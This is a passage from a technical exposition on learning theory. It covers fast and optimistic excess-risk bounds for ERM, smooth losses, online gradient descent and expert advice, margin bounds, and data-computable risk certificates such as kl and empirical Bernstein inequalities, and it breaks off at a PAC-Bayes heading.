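At exactly 50:50, both hypotheses are optimal. Their excess risks are zero but they disagree everywhere, so no B works. This failure is only a technicality. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, avoid it by comparing each hypothesis with the optimal one closest to it. This works in the finite-class proof because each hypothesis is handled separately and ERM's output makes no more training mistakes than any optimal hypothesis.

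One can seldom tell from a sample whether a Bernstein condition holds, because the condition covers hypotheses with arbitrarily small excess risk, and one cannot detect differences in risk that are much smaller than the sampling fluctuations. If each input appears only once, one also cannot distinguish labels that flip at random from a complicated but fixed labelling function.

Even a learner with a fast rate may be unable to confirm that it has succeeded. In the example with random flips, the excess risk was about 0.0008, but the empirical risk of a fixed classifier with L = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.0013. Hanashiro and colleagues study the task of deciding whether a given classifier is within ε of optimal when labels flip with a known probability of 1/4. One can either measure the classifier's error rate, which takes about 1/ε² examples, or learn h* and compare the two classifiers,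 which takes about d/ε. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method needs fewer examples than the better of these two.

When k data sources share the same h*, about (d + k)/ε examples in total are enough to learn from all of them if there is no noise. With constant noise, the learner must in effect check its classifier on each source, which raises the number to about d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε).

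### Deterministic labels

When a fixed function determines every label, a learner can also gain from seeing the same input twice, because the second label must match the first. The size of the gain depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. We write this number as diam, and Ben-David and colleagues call it K.

Their learner runs ERM but returns the observed label on every input in the training sample. Suppose the class has two hypotheses, which disagree on diam equally likely inputs with total probability q. The sample contains about nq examples from this region. ERM is likely to pick the worse hypothesis only if the difference in risk is within the sampling noise, so a wrong choice adds at most about √(q/n) to the risk. The learner has also memorised about nq of these inputs, assuming few repeat. The hypothesis it chose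 was wrong on about half of them, so memorisation lowers the risk by about nq²/(2·diam).

The gain exceeds the √(q/n) term if q is above (2·diam)^(2/3)/n. For smaller q, that term is at most (2·diam)^(1/3)/n. Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes about diam^(1/3)/ε examples.

For two hypotheses, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

8·( ln(4/δ)^(2/3)·diam^(1/3) + 2·ln(4/δ) )/ε

examples are enough. With diam = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 this is about 360,000, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 12 million for ERM without memorisation. For a class of VC dimension d, the sample size is of order diam^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithms and terms in δ, and for some classes no learner needs fewer. An earlier learner of Ben-David and Urner from 2014 used memorisation alone and needed about diam/ε.

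The new bound is smaller than the agnostic d/ε² if the diameter is below about d/ε³, which is 45 million for d = 45 and ε = 0.01. But most familiar classes, including thresholds on the real line and separating lines in the plane, have infinite diameter. Ben-David and Urner showed that learning any such class requires a sample size at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε², even with deterministic labels. An adversary can spread the region of disagreement over so many inputs that the sample almost never contains the same one twice. Memorisation then helps very little, and a fixed labelling function is as hard to predict as a nearly fair coin.

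### One distribution and a growing sample

All of these rates hold uniformly over a set of distributions. A universal rate instead describes how fast the excess risk falls as n grows for each fixed distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution.

For a finite class, this rate is exponential even without a noise condition. Let g be the smallest positive excess risk in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given suboptimal hypothesis makes no more training mistakes than h* with probability at most exp(−g²n/2), so the expected excess risk of ERM is at most N·exp(−g²n/2). A universal rate does not specify the sample size at which the fast decline begins. In the example with the two constant classifiers, g is 0.002, so the exponential factor is still 0.82 at n = 100,000 but falls to about 2·10⁻⁹ at 10 million.

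*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* shows that ERM's excess risk is o(1/√n) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension d. This can be explained by a weak Bernstein condition that every distribution satisfies. By Haussler's theorem, finitely many hypotheses are enough to come within any given distance of all the others, so hypotheses whose excess risk tends to zero must come close to an optimal classifier, which may be a limit of hypotheses outside the class. A hypothesis with excess risk Δ therefore has excess loss, relative to the nearest optimal classifier, with variance at most u(Δ), where u tends to zero with Δ. Solving Δ = √(u(Δ)·d/n) gives Δ = o(1/√n). But u can tend to zero arbitrarily slowly, so no specific rate faster than 1/√n holds for all distributions.

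Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, find the best universal rate a learner can achieve, which depends on two kinds of infinite tree. A Littlestone tree has an input at every node and a branch for each of the two labels, and for every finite path some hypothesis produces all the labels along it. In a VCL tree, each node at level k holds k inputs and has a branch for each of their 2ᵏ labellings.

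| Class | Example | ERM | Best learner | Best learner if L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | A million thresholds | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Thresholds at whole numbers, with whole-number inputs | o(1/√n) | nearly exponential | exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | Thresholds on the real line | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) | 1/n |
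| Infinite VCL tree | All labellings of the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

For thresholds on the real line, repeatedly halving an interval gives an infinite Littlestone tree. This fails for thresholds on the whole numbers, because once some input has the label 1, only finitely many thresholds remain below it. "Nearly exponential" means that for any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves a rate of exp(−ψ(n)).

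The rates in the ERM column are for the examples. Some classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have infinite VC dimension, and on these ERM can learn arbitrarily slowly while the best learner still has a nearly exponential rate.

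## Does the same bound hold for losses other than classification error?

For a finite class, the two-part bound holds for every loss with values between 0 and 1, where the risk L(h) is the expected loss of h. The excess loss D satisfies D² ≤ |D|, and |D| is at most the sum of the losses of h and h*, so the variance of D is at most Δ(h) + 2L*, as for classification error. The rest of the proof is unchanged. For a loss with values between 0 and b, dividing the loss by b, applying the bound and multiplying the result by b gives terms of order √(b·L*·K/n) and b·K/n.

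Some classes of real-valued predictors are too rich for this argument. The standard example is linear predictors h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ 1, in any number of dimensions. Neither ln N nor a dimension is a useful K here, but the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well predictions can match random signs σᵢ, is small. The average (1/n)·Σσᵢh(xᵢ) is the inner product of w with the vector (1/n)·Σσᵢxᵢ. The mean squared length of that vector is at most 1/n because the signs are independent, so R ≤ B/√n.

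If the slope of the loss, as a function of the prediction, never exceeds G, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most 2GR, or 2GB/√n for this class. This bound does not improve when L* is small. It also works poorly for the squared loss, whose slope grows with the prediction, which can be as large as B.

### Small loss, small slope

Srebro and colleagues solve both problems for smooth losses. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H times the change in the prediction. For example, (t − y)² is 2-smooth in the prediction t.

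Suppose that f is H-smooth and never negative. If we move a distance u downhill from t, the slope flattens by at most H per unit of distance, so the loss falls to at most

f(t) − |f′(t)|·u + H·u²/2.

This value cannot be negative. Setting u = |f′(t)|/H gives f(t) ≥ f′(t)²/(2H), or

|f′(t)| ≤ √(2H·f(t)).

The lemma of Srebro and colleagues has 4H instead of 2H because its proof uses H·u² for the last term. With 2H, the squared loss attains equality. The slope of the squared loss is 0.2 when the loss is 0.01 and 0.02 when the loss is 0.0001. The absolute loss |t − y| is not smooth, because its slope has size 1 however small the loss is.

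The loss must be non-negative everywhere, even at predictions the learner is not allowed to make. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives the example of (w + 1)² for w between 0 and 1. Subtracting its minimum of 1 leaves a loss that is zero at w = 0 but has slope 2 there. The lemma fails because this loss is negative just to the left of 0.

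### From slopes to excess risk

Srebro and colleagues begin with a heuristic. Only the slope near ERM's output ĥ should matter, so they replace G in the bound 2GR with √(4H·L(ĥ)):

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4R·√(H·L(ĥ)).

The unknown is on both sides, as in the proof for finite classes, and the same rule for quadratic inequalities gives

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4R·√(H·L*) + 16H·R².

This is the two-part bound with H·R² in place of K/n. For linear predictors of length at most B, H·R² is at most HB²/n, so the complexity is HB².

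The heuristic uses a slope at the average loss, but some examples have a much larger loss than average. It also considers only one hypothesis, although ĥ depends on the sample. The proof therefore uses local Rademacher complexity, the complexity of the hypotheses with empirical risk at most r. By the slope lemma, the slope of √f, which is f′/(2√f), is at most √(H/2). Suppose that two hypotheses make predictions within u of each other on every example, and let a and b be their losses on one example. Then √a and √b differ by at most u·√(H/2), and multiplying by √a + √b and squaring gives

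(a − b)² ≤ H·u²·(a + b).

Averaged over the sample, the right-hand side is at most 2H·u²·r. The losses of the two hypotheses therefore differ by at most u·√(2Hr) in root mean square, and this limit tightens as r shrinks. Chaining then bounds the local complexity by 21·√(6Hr)·ln^1.5(64n)·R. The fixed point of this bound is r = 2646·H·ln³(64n)·R².

The resulting theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

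√L*·( √H·ln^1.5(n)·R + √(b·ln(1/δ)/n) ) + H·ln³(n)·R² + b·ln(1/δ)/n,

where b is the range of the loss. The class need not be convex, and neither need the loss. But the constant can be as large as 10⁵, and for HB² = 1 the fixed point alone stays above 1 until n reaches about 25 million.

Here R is the worst-case Rademacher complexity, the largest value over all possible samples. Srebro and colleagues point out that the average over samples is not enough in general. Foygel and Srebro had found a counterexample with the squared loss in matrix completion, which means predicting the missing entries of a matrix.

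### Rates for different losses and classes

Srebro and colleagues compare three kinds of loss on two kinds of class. One kind of class has predictions between −1 and 1 and finite pseudo-dimension d, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. For the other, only the Rademacher complexity is bounded, as for the linear predictors above. The table omits logarithms and constants.

| Loss | Dimension d | Length at most B |
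|---|---|---|
| Slope at most G | √(G·d·L*/n) + G·d/n | G·B/√n |
| H-smooth | √(H·d·L*/n) + H·d/n | √(HB²·L*/n) + HB²/n |
| H-smooth and λ-strongly convex | (H/λ)·H·d/n | √(HB²·L*/n) + HB²/n |

The slope of a λ-strongly convex loss increases by at least λ per unit increase in the prediction. For the squared loss, λ = 2.

The two columns differ because the two classes contain different numbers of distinguishable predictors. With dimension d, the fine steps in chaining add little to the bound, as for a VC class. For the class of bounded length, the logarithm of the number of predictors more than u apart is about B²/u², so steps of size u contribute about u·√(B²/u²)/√n = B/√n for every u. Restricting the class to low-risk hypotheses removes the coarse steps but not the fine ones, so the total falls only if the loss itself becomes flatter.

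In the last row, strong convexity gives the Bernstein condition with β = 1 for convex classes, so the rate is fast for any L* when the dimension is finite. Strong convexity does not help with the class of bounded length, which contains too many predictors close to h*.

### Why the slow rates are unavoidable

The rate G·B/√n for a loss that isn't smooth cannot improve even when L* = 0. In one example, the inputs are 2n coordinate directions, all equally likely, and a fair coin decides whether the label of each is 1/√n or −1/√n. The weight vector with these labels as its coordinates has length √2 and predicts every label exactly, so L* = 0 for B = √2.

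A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the directions unseen. On an unseen direction, every prediction has an expected absolute loss of at least 1/√n, because the two possible labels are 2/√n apart. The expected risk of any learner is therefore at least 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for n = 10,000. With the squared loss, each of these mistakes adds a loss of only about 1/n, and every weight vector of length at most √2 has a risk of at most 4/n.

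The second example uses the squared loss, which is both smooth and strongly convex. The inputs are d coordinate directions with d = √n/σ, and the label of each direction is ±1/(2√d) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so L* = σ². The best weight vector has length 1/2, and the class contains all vectors of length at most 1. The excess risk of w is its squared distance from the best vector, divided by d.

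The sample contains about n/d noisy labels for each direction, so averaging them leaves a squared error of σ²d/n. If ERM returns these averages, its excess risk is

σ²·d/n = σ/√n = √(L*/n).

If the averages form a vector longer than 1, ERM returns a vector of length 1. That vector is at least 1/2 away from the best one, so the excess risk is at least 1/(4d) = √L*/(4√n). With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, there are 1,000 directions with about 10 labels each, and the excess risk is between about 0.00025 and 0.001.

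No other learner can do much better. The average label of a direction has a mean only half a standard deviation from zero, so the learner often cannot tell whether that mean is positive or negative, as with the almost fair coins in the lower bound for classification.

For losses that are smooth but not strongly convex, the square-root term can appear even in one dimension. Srebro and colleagues use a loss that is quadratic near the correct prediction and linear further away. When a label is 1 or −1 with almost equal probability, learning which is more likely is again the problem of finding which side an almost fair coin favours.

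The dimension in the second example grows with n. If the distribution is fixed instead, different columns of the table apply at different sample sizes. For example, suppose a linear regression problem has inputs and a true weight vector of length about 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 10,000 dimensions. Up to constants, the excess risk of ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of w, is the smaller of 1/n + 0.1/√n and 100/n. It falls like 1/n until it reaches L* = 0.01 at about 100 examples, then like 0.1/√n until about a million examples. The dimension matters only beyond that point, where the rate is 100/n.

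### Gradient descent

For convex losses, online gradient descent, a special case of mirror descent, attains the two-part bound with small constants. In round i, the learner chooses a weight vector wᵢ, sees an example and incurs a loss. It then takes a step of size η against the gradient gᵢ of that loss and, if the result lies outside the allowed set, moves to the nearest point inside.

Let S be the learner's total loss over n rounds and S* that of a fixed competitor w* with ‖w*‖² ≤ 2B². Starting from zero, the standard analysis tracks the squared distance to w*. Each step changes it by at most −2η times the excess loss of that round, plus η²‖gᵢ‖². Since the distance cannot become negative, summing over the rounds gives

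S − S* ≤ B²/η + (η/2)·Σ‖gᵢ‖² ≤ B²/η + ηH·S.

The second step applies the slope lemma to gradients, ‖gᵢ‖² ≤ 2H·(loss in round i). Let L̄ be an upper bound on S*/n. The step size

η = B² / ( HB² + √(H²B⁴ + HB²·n·L̄) )

then gives the average regret in the theorem of Srebro and colleagues (whose printed step size lacks the B² in the numerator):

(S − S*)/n ≤ 4HB²/n + 2√(HB²·L̄/n).

For HB² = 50, n = 100,000 and L̄ = 0.01, this is 0.0065. The bound contains no logarithm or probability because it holds for every sequence of examples.

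The step size depends on L̄, so the learner needs an estimate of the best loss. Sakaue describes a way around this that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. They set each step size from the gradients seen so far, which leads to

S − S* ≤ 8H·D² + D·√(8H·S*),

where D is the diameter of the allowed set (a small constant that keeps the first step finite is left out). In the example D² is 8B², and the bound on the average regret rises from 0.0065 to 0.050.

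The algorithm can learn from a random sample by running once through the n examples and returning the average of the wᵢ. Each wᵢ depends only on earlier examples, so its expected loss on example i equals its expected risk. Because the loss is convex, the risk of the average vector is at most the average of the risks. The regret bound therefore also bounds the expected excess risk, but it does not show how often the excess risk is much larger than this bound. Srebro and colleagues prove a similar bound, with constants 256 and 45 in place of 4 and 2, for minimising the empirical risk plus a multiple of ‖w‖².

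Sakaue's own algorithm does not need smoothness, but its regret grows with the dimension d. On the unit ball, with slopes of at most 1, its total regret is of order √d + d^(1/4)·√S*, where S* is the competitor's total loss in excess of the smallest possible loss in each round. This is consistent with the absolute-loss example, where d = 2n and S* = 0, so the average regret is of order √d/n = √(2/n), the same order as the lower bound.

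### Sparse predictors and expert advice

Mirror descent can also measure distance by entropy, which suits predictors with few non-zero weights. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates between −1 and 1, and some predictor uses only k of them, which are uncorrelated. Srebro and colleagues show that this predictor's risk can serve as L* in a two-part bound with K = k·ln d. With k = 5 and a million coordinates, K is only about 69.

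The same method underlies prediction with expert advice, in which the learner follows a weighted average of N experts with losses between 0 and 1. Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997) developed the early small-loss bounds for this problem. Give each expert a weight of exp(−η·(its total loss so far)), so that the weights initially add up to N. If the learner loses q in some round, the sum of the weights shrinks by a factor of at most

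1 − (1 − e^(−η))·q ≤ exp(−(1 − e^(−η))·q),

because exp(−ηx) lies below the straight line between its values at x = 0 and x = 1. After the last round, the sum is still at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−η·L*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

S ≤ (η·L* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−η)),

and η = ln(1 + √(2·ln N/L*)) yields

S − L* ≤ √(2L*·ln N) + ln N.

With a million experts, 100,000 rounds and L* = 1,000, the regret is at most 180, compared with 831 under the worst-case bound √(n·ln N/2), which ignores L*. K is ln N, as with finite classes, but the losses need not be random, and the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

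The number of experts may be too large for this method to be practical. If the experts are all subsets of a set of m elements, the learner has to update 2ᵐ weights. For submodular losses, which have diminishing returns, Sakaue's algorithm attains the same order of regret, m + √(m·L*), without listing the subsets.

### Margins

A small excess in a smooth loss does not guarantee an equally small excess in classification error. Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, warns that smoothing a surrogate loss, which replaces classification error during training, can make the classification error worse. Suppose that the labels are 1 and −1 and one is likelier than the other by 0.1. Predicting the wrong sign then adds 0.1 to the classification error but may add only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared loss, so the learner has to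 bring the excess squared loss below 0.01 to rule out the wrong sign. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − yt), for label y and prediction t, has a kink, and the wrong sign adds at least 0.1 to it.

Margin bounds avoid this conversion. They bound the classification error of the sign of h(x) by the margin error, the fraction of training examples with y·h(x) < ρ for some margin ρ > 0. A loss that equals 1 for y·h(x) ≤ 0, then falls to 0 at y·h(x) = ρ and stays there, lies between the classification error and the margin error. If the loss falls in a straight line, its kinks limit the rate to 1/√n. Srebro and colleagues instead use half a period of a cosine, which is smooth with H = π²/(2ρ²), and obtain the two-part form with R²/ρ² in place of K/n, up to logarithms.

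Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, reach a similar result by the ghost sample argument. They choose a finite set of predictors such that every h is within ρ/2 of some member g on all 2n examples. If h misclassifies an example, g has a margin of at most ρ/2 there, and if g has a margin below ρ/2, h has one below ρ. The union bound therefore needs to cover only the finite set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

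L(h) ≤ M + 2√(M·a) + 4a,

where M is the margin error of h and a is the logarithm of the expected size of the finite set plus ln(4/δ), all divided by n. For linear predictors, a is of order (B/ρ)²/n up to logarithms.

The factor M under the root also changes which margin gives the smallest bound. Suppose that B = 1 and n = 100,000, that 1% of the examples have a margin below 0.1, and that 0.2% have one below 0.05. Without logarithms and with a constant of 1 on the linear term, the bound is 1.7% for ρ = 0.1 and 1.2% for ρ = 0.05. The older form M + √((B/ρ)²/n) gives 4.2% and 6.5%, which is smaller at the larger margin.

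### Regression that fits the noise

The Rademacher complexity in these examples shrinks as n grows. It may not shrink in a model with more parameters than training examples, because a predictor that fits noisy labels exactly needs a long weight vector. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, study linear regression on Gaussian inputs with noise of variance σ² and show that R² is about as large as σ² in some such cases. An optimistic rate with constant c then gives a predictor with zero training error a bound of c·σ². Since no predictor has a risk below σ², this bound can show that fitting the noise was harmless only if c = 1. They put the corresponding factor in the theorem of Srebro and colleagues at 200,000·ln³n.

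Their own bound has the constant 1. Ignoring lower-order terms, every w in the class satisfies

L(w) ≤ ( √L̂(w) + R )² = L̂(w) + 2R·√L̂(w) + R².

The proof uses an inequality of Gordon that compares Gaussian processes, and the result holds only for this Gaussian model.

Ordinary least squares with half as many dimensions as examples shows how tight the method is. A version of the bound that adapts to the distance from the true weights has R = √((d/n)·(L − σ²)), and the training error of least squares is about σ²/2. With σ² = 1, the inequality becomes

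L ≤ ( √(1/2) + √((L − 1)/2) )²,

which simplifies to (L − 2)² ≤ 0. The only solution is L = 2, and this is also the true risk for large n.

The bound also explains why the amount of regularisation sometimes hardly matters. The true weight vector has a training error near σ² and, in the favourable cases, a negligible R. The shortest vector that fits every label has zero training error and R close to σ. Between these two vectors, √L̂ falls by about as much as R rises, so the bound stays near σ². In a simulation with 600 examples and 20 times as many dimensions, the risk of ridge regression stayed roughly constant once w was longer than the true vector.

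The form of this bound depends on the square root of the loss having a bounded slope, which is a weaker condition than smoothness. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) extends the bound to all non-negative losses with this property. One example is (|t| − y)². It is not smooth, because it has a kink at t = 0 when y > 0, but the slope of its square root never exceeds 1.

### Approximation error in place of L*

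With the squared loss, L* may be large simply because the labels are noisy. The relevant quantity is then how far the best predictor in the class is from the best predictor overall. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, apply this idea to flow matching, a type of generative model in which a neural network v learns to move random noise step by step until it looks like the data. The simplest version draws a noise point and a data point, picks a random position on the line between them, and trains the network to predict the difference between the two end points. The lines between many different pairs pass through the same position, so even the ideal network v° has a large squared loss.

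Let v* be the best network in the class, ε its mean squared distance from v°, and Δ the excess risk of v over v*. The noise in the targets adds the same amount to every network's risk, so the mean squared distance of v from v° is ε + Δ. By the triangle inequality,

E‖v − v*‖² ≤ ( √(ε + Δ) + √ε )² ≤ 2Δ + 4ε.

In classification, the corresponding bound was P(h ≠ h*) ≤ Δ + 2L*. The right-hand side here is twice that, with the approximation error ε in place of L*.

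Inserting this in the proof for finite classes would give a square-root term of order √(ε·K/n). Sahoo and colleagues instead use a localisation argument that keeps ε as an additive term. With P the number of parameters, they bound E‖v − v*‖² by a quantity of order P/n, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the loss, plus 8ε. They want v to be close to v°, and even v* is at distance ε from it, so the additive term worsens their result by only a constant factor.

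If ε is negligible, about P/s² examples are enough to bring the generated distribution within s of the true one in Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. Earlier analyses required on the order of 1/s⁴ examples. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact empirical minimiser, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Nevertheless, in experiments with a four-layer network on data in 2 to 32 dimensions, the excess error of the straight-line version fell at a rate close to 1/n.

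## Can the bound be computed from the data?

We can't evaluate the two-part bound on a real problem because L* is unknown, but we can compute a version that replaces L* with the observed error. The simplest setting is a classifier trained on other data and then tested on n held-out examples. It is a single hypothesis fixed in advance, so K is ln(1/δ). Suppose it makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 held-out examples, and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality puts its risk below 0.0222, more than twice the observed error of 0.01. Bernstein's inequality would give a tighter bound, but it requires the variance, which depends on the unknown risk.

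### The kl inequality

Let p be the risk and q a smaller error rate. A particular sequence of right and wrong answers with j mistakes has probability pʲ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ if the risk is p, and qʲ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ʲ if it is q. The ratio of the first to the second increases with j, and at j = nq it equals exp(−n·kl(q, p)), where kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) is the binary relative entropy from the Occam's razor bound. So every sequence with at most nq mistakes is at most exp(−n·kl(q, p)) times as likely under p as under q. The probabilities under q add up to at most 1, and therefore

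P(p̂ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n·kl(q, p)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either p̂ is at least p or

kl(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The left-hand side grows as p moves up from p̂. The upper limit on the risk is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. No formula gives this p, so Seldin recommends finding it by binary search. For 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.0126.

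Simpler lower bounds on kl lead to explicit limits. Replacing kl(p̂, p) with 2(p − p̂)² gives back Hoeffding's inequality, so the kl inequality is never worse than Hoeffding's. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, prove that kl(q, p) ≥ p − √(2pq − q²) for p > q. Solving for p gives

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂·K/n) + K/n,

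with K = ln(1/δ). This has the square-root term and the linear term of the two-part bound, with p̂ in place of L*. In the example it gives 0.0127, so the convenience of a formula costs almost nothing. When p̂ = 0 it reduces to K/n, which is about the lowest limit that any rule can justify for a classifier that made no mistakes.

### From risk to excess risk

An upper bound of 0.0126 on the classifier's risk does not determine its excess risk. The excess could be anything from zero, if the classifier is the best hypothesis in the class, to the classifier's whole risk, if the best hypothesis makes no errors. Bounding the excess also requires a lower bound on L*.

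ERM on a finite class provides one. The best hypothesis h* does not depend on the sample, so a single application of the kl inequality in the other direction shows that L* is at least L̂(h*) − √(2·L̂(h*)·ln(1/δ)/n). ERM's training error L̂ is no larger than L̂(h*), so we can put L̂ in this expression and it remains a valid lower limit. The upper limit on ERM's own risk does need the union bound. Giving each side half of δ, we get

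L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(2L̂·ln(2N/δ)/n) + ln(2N/δ)/n + √(2L̂·ln(2/δ)/n).

Every quantity on the right-hand side is observable. For a million hypotheses, 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 1%, the bound is 0.0029. The sharper finite-class theorem gave 0.0032 for L* = 0.01, but computing that value requires knowing the best error L*.

This works only if the learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. Training a neural network does not guarantee that, so the network's training error may not give a lower bound on L*. Certificates for neural networks therefore bound the risk, but not how far it is above L*.

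### The empirical Bernstein inequality

The second tool estimates the variance from the sample. Let V be the sample variance of the n losses, which may take any values between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)).

The proof first limits the true variance v. A sample variance fluctuates less when the true variance is small, and Maurer and Pontil show that

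v ≤ V + √(2v·ln(1/δ)/(n−1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The unknown v is again on both sides, and solving for it gives √v ≤ √V + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n−1)). Inserting this in Bernstein's inequality, with δ/2 for each step, produces the result. The 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about the variance.

The table gives upper limits on the risk for 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the binomial distribution directly instead of an inequality.

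| Mistakes | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Explicit form of kl | kl | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0222 | 0.0136 | 0.0127 | 0.0126 | 0.0118 |
| 1,000 | 0.1122 | 0.1090 | 0.1080 | 0.1075 | 0.1051 |

For counting mistakes, the kl inequality gives a tighter bound than empirical Bernstein in every row. Seldin explains that this can reverse for other losses between 0 and 1. The kl inequality still holds for them, but its proof replaces each loss with a coin flip of the same mean, which has the largest variance possible for that mean. If all 10,000 losses are exactly 1/2, the kl inequality gives an upper bound of 0.512 on the risk, and empirical Bernstein gives 0.5009.

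Wu and Seldin's split-kl inequality combines the advantages of both when the loss has few possible values. If the values are 0, 1/2 and 1, the loss is the average of two indicators, one for a loss of at least 1/2 and one for a loss of 1. Applying the kl inequality to each indicator with failure probability δ/2, then averaging the two limits, gives a limit of 0.5002 in the same example.

### Penalising the variance

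If a bound depends on the variance, a learner can minimise the bound instead of the training error. Maurer and Pontil call this sample variance penalisation. It chooses the hypothesis with the smallest

L̂(h) + λ·√(V(h)/n),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and λ = 0 is ERM. For a class of N hypotheses and λ = √(18·ln(30N/δ)), they show that the excess risk is at most

√(32·v*·ln(30N/δ)/n) + 22·ln(30N/δ)/(n−1)

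with probability at least 1 − δ, where v* is the variance of the loss of h*. If h* has a constant loss, the excess risk is of order K/n, however large that loss is.

Their example has two hypotheses, one whose loss is always 1/2 and one whose loss is 0 or 1 with mean 1/2 + ε. ERM picks the second whenever its average loss on the sample falls below 1/2. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, this happens on about 16% of samples, because the standard deviation of the average is also 0.005. If ε = 1/(2√n), the probability stays near 16% for every n, so ERM's expected excess risk is about 0.08/√n. With λ = 2.5, the penalty on the second hypothesis is 0.0125 at n = 10,000. The learner then picks that hypothesis only if its average loss falls at least 3.5 standard deviations below its mean, which happens on about 1 sample in 4,000.

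This advantage does not carry over to classification error, where the variance is L̂(1 − L̂), up to a factor n/(n−1). Among hypotheses with training error below 1/2, the penalty therefore grows with the training error, and the learner makes the same choice as ERM.

The Bernstein condition limits the variance of the difference between two losses, whereas Maurer and Pontil's bound contains v*, the variance of the loss of h* alone. When labels flip at random, v* is large, but ERM still converges quickly. In the two-hypothesis example, ERM converges slowly even though v* is zero.

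Maurer and Pontil tested the method in a simulation with 500 hypotheses. Each hypothesis had a loss of a − b or a + b with equal probability. They drew a uniformly between 1/4 and 3/4 and b uniformly between 0 and 1/4, independently for every hypothesis. For sample sizes from 10 to 500, they compared variance penalisation at λ = 2.5 with ERM, averaging over 10,000 problems. Variance penalisation consistently had lower excess risk, but they point out that the gain was small compared with the risk of the best hypotheses, which was around 1/4. The simulation also suits the method, since low-risk hypotheses with almost no variance are common in it.

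### A convex version

The penalised objective is generally not convex even if the loss is, so it can be hard to minimise. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) replaces it with the largest weighted loss over all weights pᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy Σ(n·pᵢ − 1)² ≤ 2ρ. ERM instead gives each example the weight 1/n.

Let pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most 2ρ/n². Moving weight from easy to hard examples raises the average loss by Σuᵢ·(loss of example i − mean loss), which is at most √(2ρ·V/n) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary can attain this value unless doing so requires a negative weight, which happens only if the variance is small. When the adversary can attain it, the worst case equals the penalised objective, L̂ + √(2ρ·V/n). The worst case is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions, so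 gradient descent can minimise it.

Duchi and Namkoong prove a gap between the two learners for estimating a median. The data are 0 with probability 1/√n and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is |θ − x| − |x|. The best θ is 0, and its loss is always zero. For n ≥ 20, ERM has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. The robust learner's excess risk is at most 45·ln(n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. This guarantee drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000.

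The results on real data are mixed. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein, from 6,590 examples of which 1,360 were positive. Over 50 random splits, logistic regression with ERM had a test error of 6.4%, and the robust version with ρ = 10,000 had 5.7%. The error on the rare positive class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, and on the common class it rose from 3.2% to 3.3%. But the logistic loss, which the method is supposed to control, rose from 0.17 to 0.30 on the test data. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the classification error still fell.

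On about 800,000 Reuters news articles, the robust learner with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8% of the articles in the rarest category, compared with 67.6% for ERM. Its precision on that category was slightly lower, at 86.6% compared with 89.0%, and fell to 74.8% when ρ was ten times larger.

### PAC-Bayes

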